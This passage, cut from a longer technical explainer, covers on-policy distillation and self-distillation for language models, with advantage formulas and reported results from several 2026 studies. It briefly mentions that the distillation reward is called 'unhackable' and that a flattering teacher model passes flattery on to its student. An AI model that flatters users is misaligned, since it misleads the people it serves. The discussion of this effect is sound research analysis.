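$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

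Suppose the student begins "The Apollo program culminated" and gave "culminated" a probability of 0.2. A teacher that is good at talking to children might give it 0.001, so the word's advantage is −5.3. If the next word is "in" and both models give it a probability of 0.95, its advantage is zero. The average penalty over the student's tokens is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher.

Thinking Machines compared this directly with reinforcement learning. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. The researchers estimate that teaching the copy took 50 to 100 times less computation. This estimate excludes the computation used to train the teacher, so it measures only how efficiently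 a model can copy a strategy that another model has already found.

The method can also transfer behaviour closer to what RLHF teaches. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned a Qwen assistant on a mix of company documents and chat, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 79 per cent. Further training with the original assistant as the teacher raised the score to 83 per cent, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

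Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher would be likely to behave the same way. The reward doesn't protect against the teacher's own mistakes, though, so if the teacher flatters users, the student will learn to flatter them too.

The teacher's scores can also be misleading after the student has made a mistake. In one example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the words that begin the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them. Penalising the early words is useful if the student can take another approach. Otherwise, most of the later scores train it to continue a mistaken argument.

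This may help explain a result in *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which restricted distillation to mathematics problems that the student was failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training wasn't concentrated on failures. The falling loss therefore didn't show whether the student was improving, much as with DPO.

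The choice of teacher matters too. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that even a teacher with higher test scores must have a way of thinking compatible with the student's, and abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training.

### The model as its own teacher

The best available model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can act as its own teacher if it gets extra information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program, then receives the error message or a successful attempt. With this information, it recalculates the probability of every token in its original program, and tokens that are now less likely get a negative advantage.

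With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method reached 48.8 per cent on recent programming problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. To separate the effect of the feedback's content from that of scoring each token, the researchers also averaged all the scores for an answer into one number. This still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method, so both the content of the feedback and the token-by-token scoring helped.

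The method needs a model that can make good use of the feedback. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than GRPO. It also needs a teacher that changes slowly or not at all. When the teacher changed at the same rate as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually diverged. Freezing the teacher gave 48.8 per cent, and letting it change slowly gave about 50.

Correct information can still make a bad teacher. The advantage in self-distillation is

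$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the extra information. It measures how much more likely the token becomes once the model knows $f$. If $f$ is the solution to a mathematics problem, the model has little reason to write "wait" or "maybe". Should the probability of "wait" fall from 0.2 to 0.01, its advantage is −3.0, even if a student who doesn't know the solution needs to stop and check at that point.

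Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this effect on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its unaided answers averaged about 13,000 tokens, including 183 words that express doubt. Answers it wrote after seeing a full solution averaged about 1,900 tokens, including 9 such words. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct unaided answers lowered its score on the 2024 AIME competition from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent. Fine-tuning it instead on 800 correct answers written after seeing the solution lowered the score to 20.2 per cent.

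On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also lowered the AIME score, by about 40 per cent of its original value, while GRPO raised it slightly. Hiding the reasoning part of the solution from the teacher made the drop smaller. The same kind of training works well on chemistry questions. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because those questions cover a narrower range, so a model can do well without much exploration.

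### Does denser feedback make training more stable?

In Gernitis' project, distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher gave the densest reward and trained stably, so density alone didn't cause training with the step-level reward to collapse. The student's responses also grew towards the length limit but, like the teacher's, still contained final answers. Accuracy reached only about 43 per cent, less than with the final-answer reward, because the student was rewarded for resembling the teacher and not directly for being right.

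Stronger evidence shows that training on token-level feedback can collapse too. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with several rounds of action, using a self-teacher that was given additional instructions. Within 12 steps, the policy's entropy rose from 0.009 to 1.27, and the reward later fell to zero. With GRPO, entropy stayed below 0.01. According to the paper, the student couldn't match its targets without the teacher's information, so it spread its probability over many tokens. The usual problem in reinforcement learning is the opposite, with entropy falling too low.

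A better-informed teacher may not help if the student can't learn what the teacher does better. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that the self-teacher was often better than the student at search tasks, but the student got worse and started producing stock phrases that had little to do with the question.

Collapse can also occur while a model's score is rising. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, cites an experiment in which the success rate of single attempts rose from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The model had become more reliable on its usual solutions but had lost some of the rare ones.

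A rough calculation shows why the accuracy of feedback matters so much. A label that is right 73 per cent of the time carries 0.16 bits. If a teacher gives 300 separate verdicts on an answer, each right 51 per cent of the time, together they carry at most

$$300 \times (1 - H(0.51)) \approx 0.09 \text{ bits}$$

At 55 per cent accuracy, the limit is about 2.2 bits. These totals assume that the verdicts' errors are independent, but a teacher's errors usually aren't. A teacher that wrongly penalises hesitation will do so wherever it appears, so more scores from that teacher only repeat the mistake.

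Robert and Qader describe a study in which only about half of a teacher's token scores pushed the student towards success. Its researchers estimated that training on those tokens alone would improve the signal 10 to 15 times, but picking them out requires knowing how the attempt will end, and no method has yet achieved the gain. More selective feedback did work in another experiment they review, where a critic copied the correct steps of a student's solution word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Showing the self-teacher this corrected solution gave 5.3 points more accuracy than showing it a reference solution, and 16.1 points more than GRPO. The reference solution changed the teacher's scores at every token, including those in steps that were already right.

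Developers can also combine the dense reward with a sparse but reliable one. Hübotter and colleagues did this by averaging the advantages calculated from the two rewards, with 90 per cent of the weight on those from GRPO, which uses the sparse reward. This clearly helped their smallest Qwen3 model, whose token scores were unreliable, but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. In programming, the sparse reward comes from running tests. In RLHF, it would come from a reward model that may share the teacher's mistakes. Developers would therefore still need new human comparisons to find out when both the reward model and the teacher were wrong.
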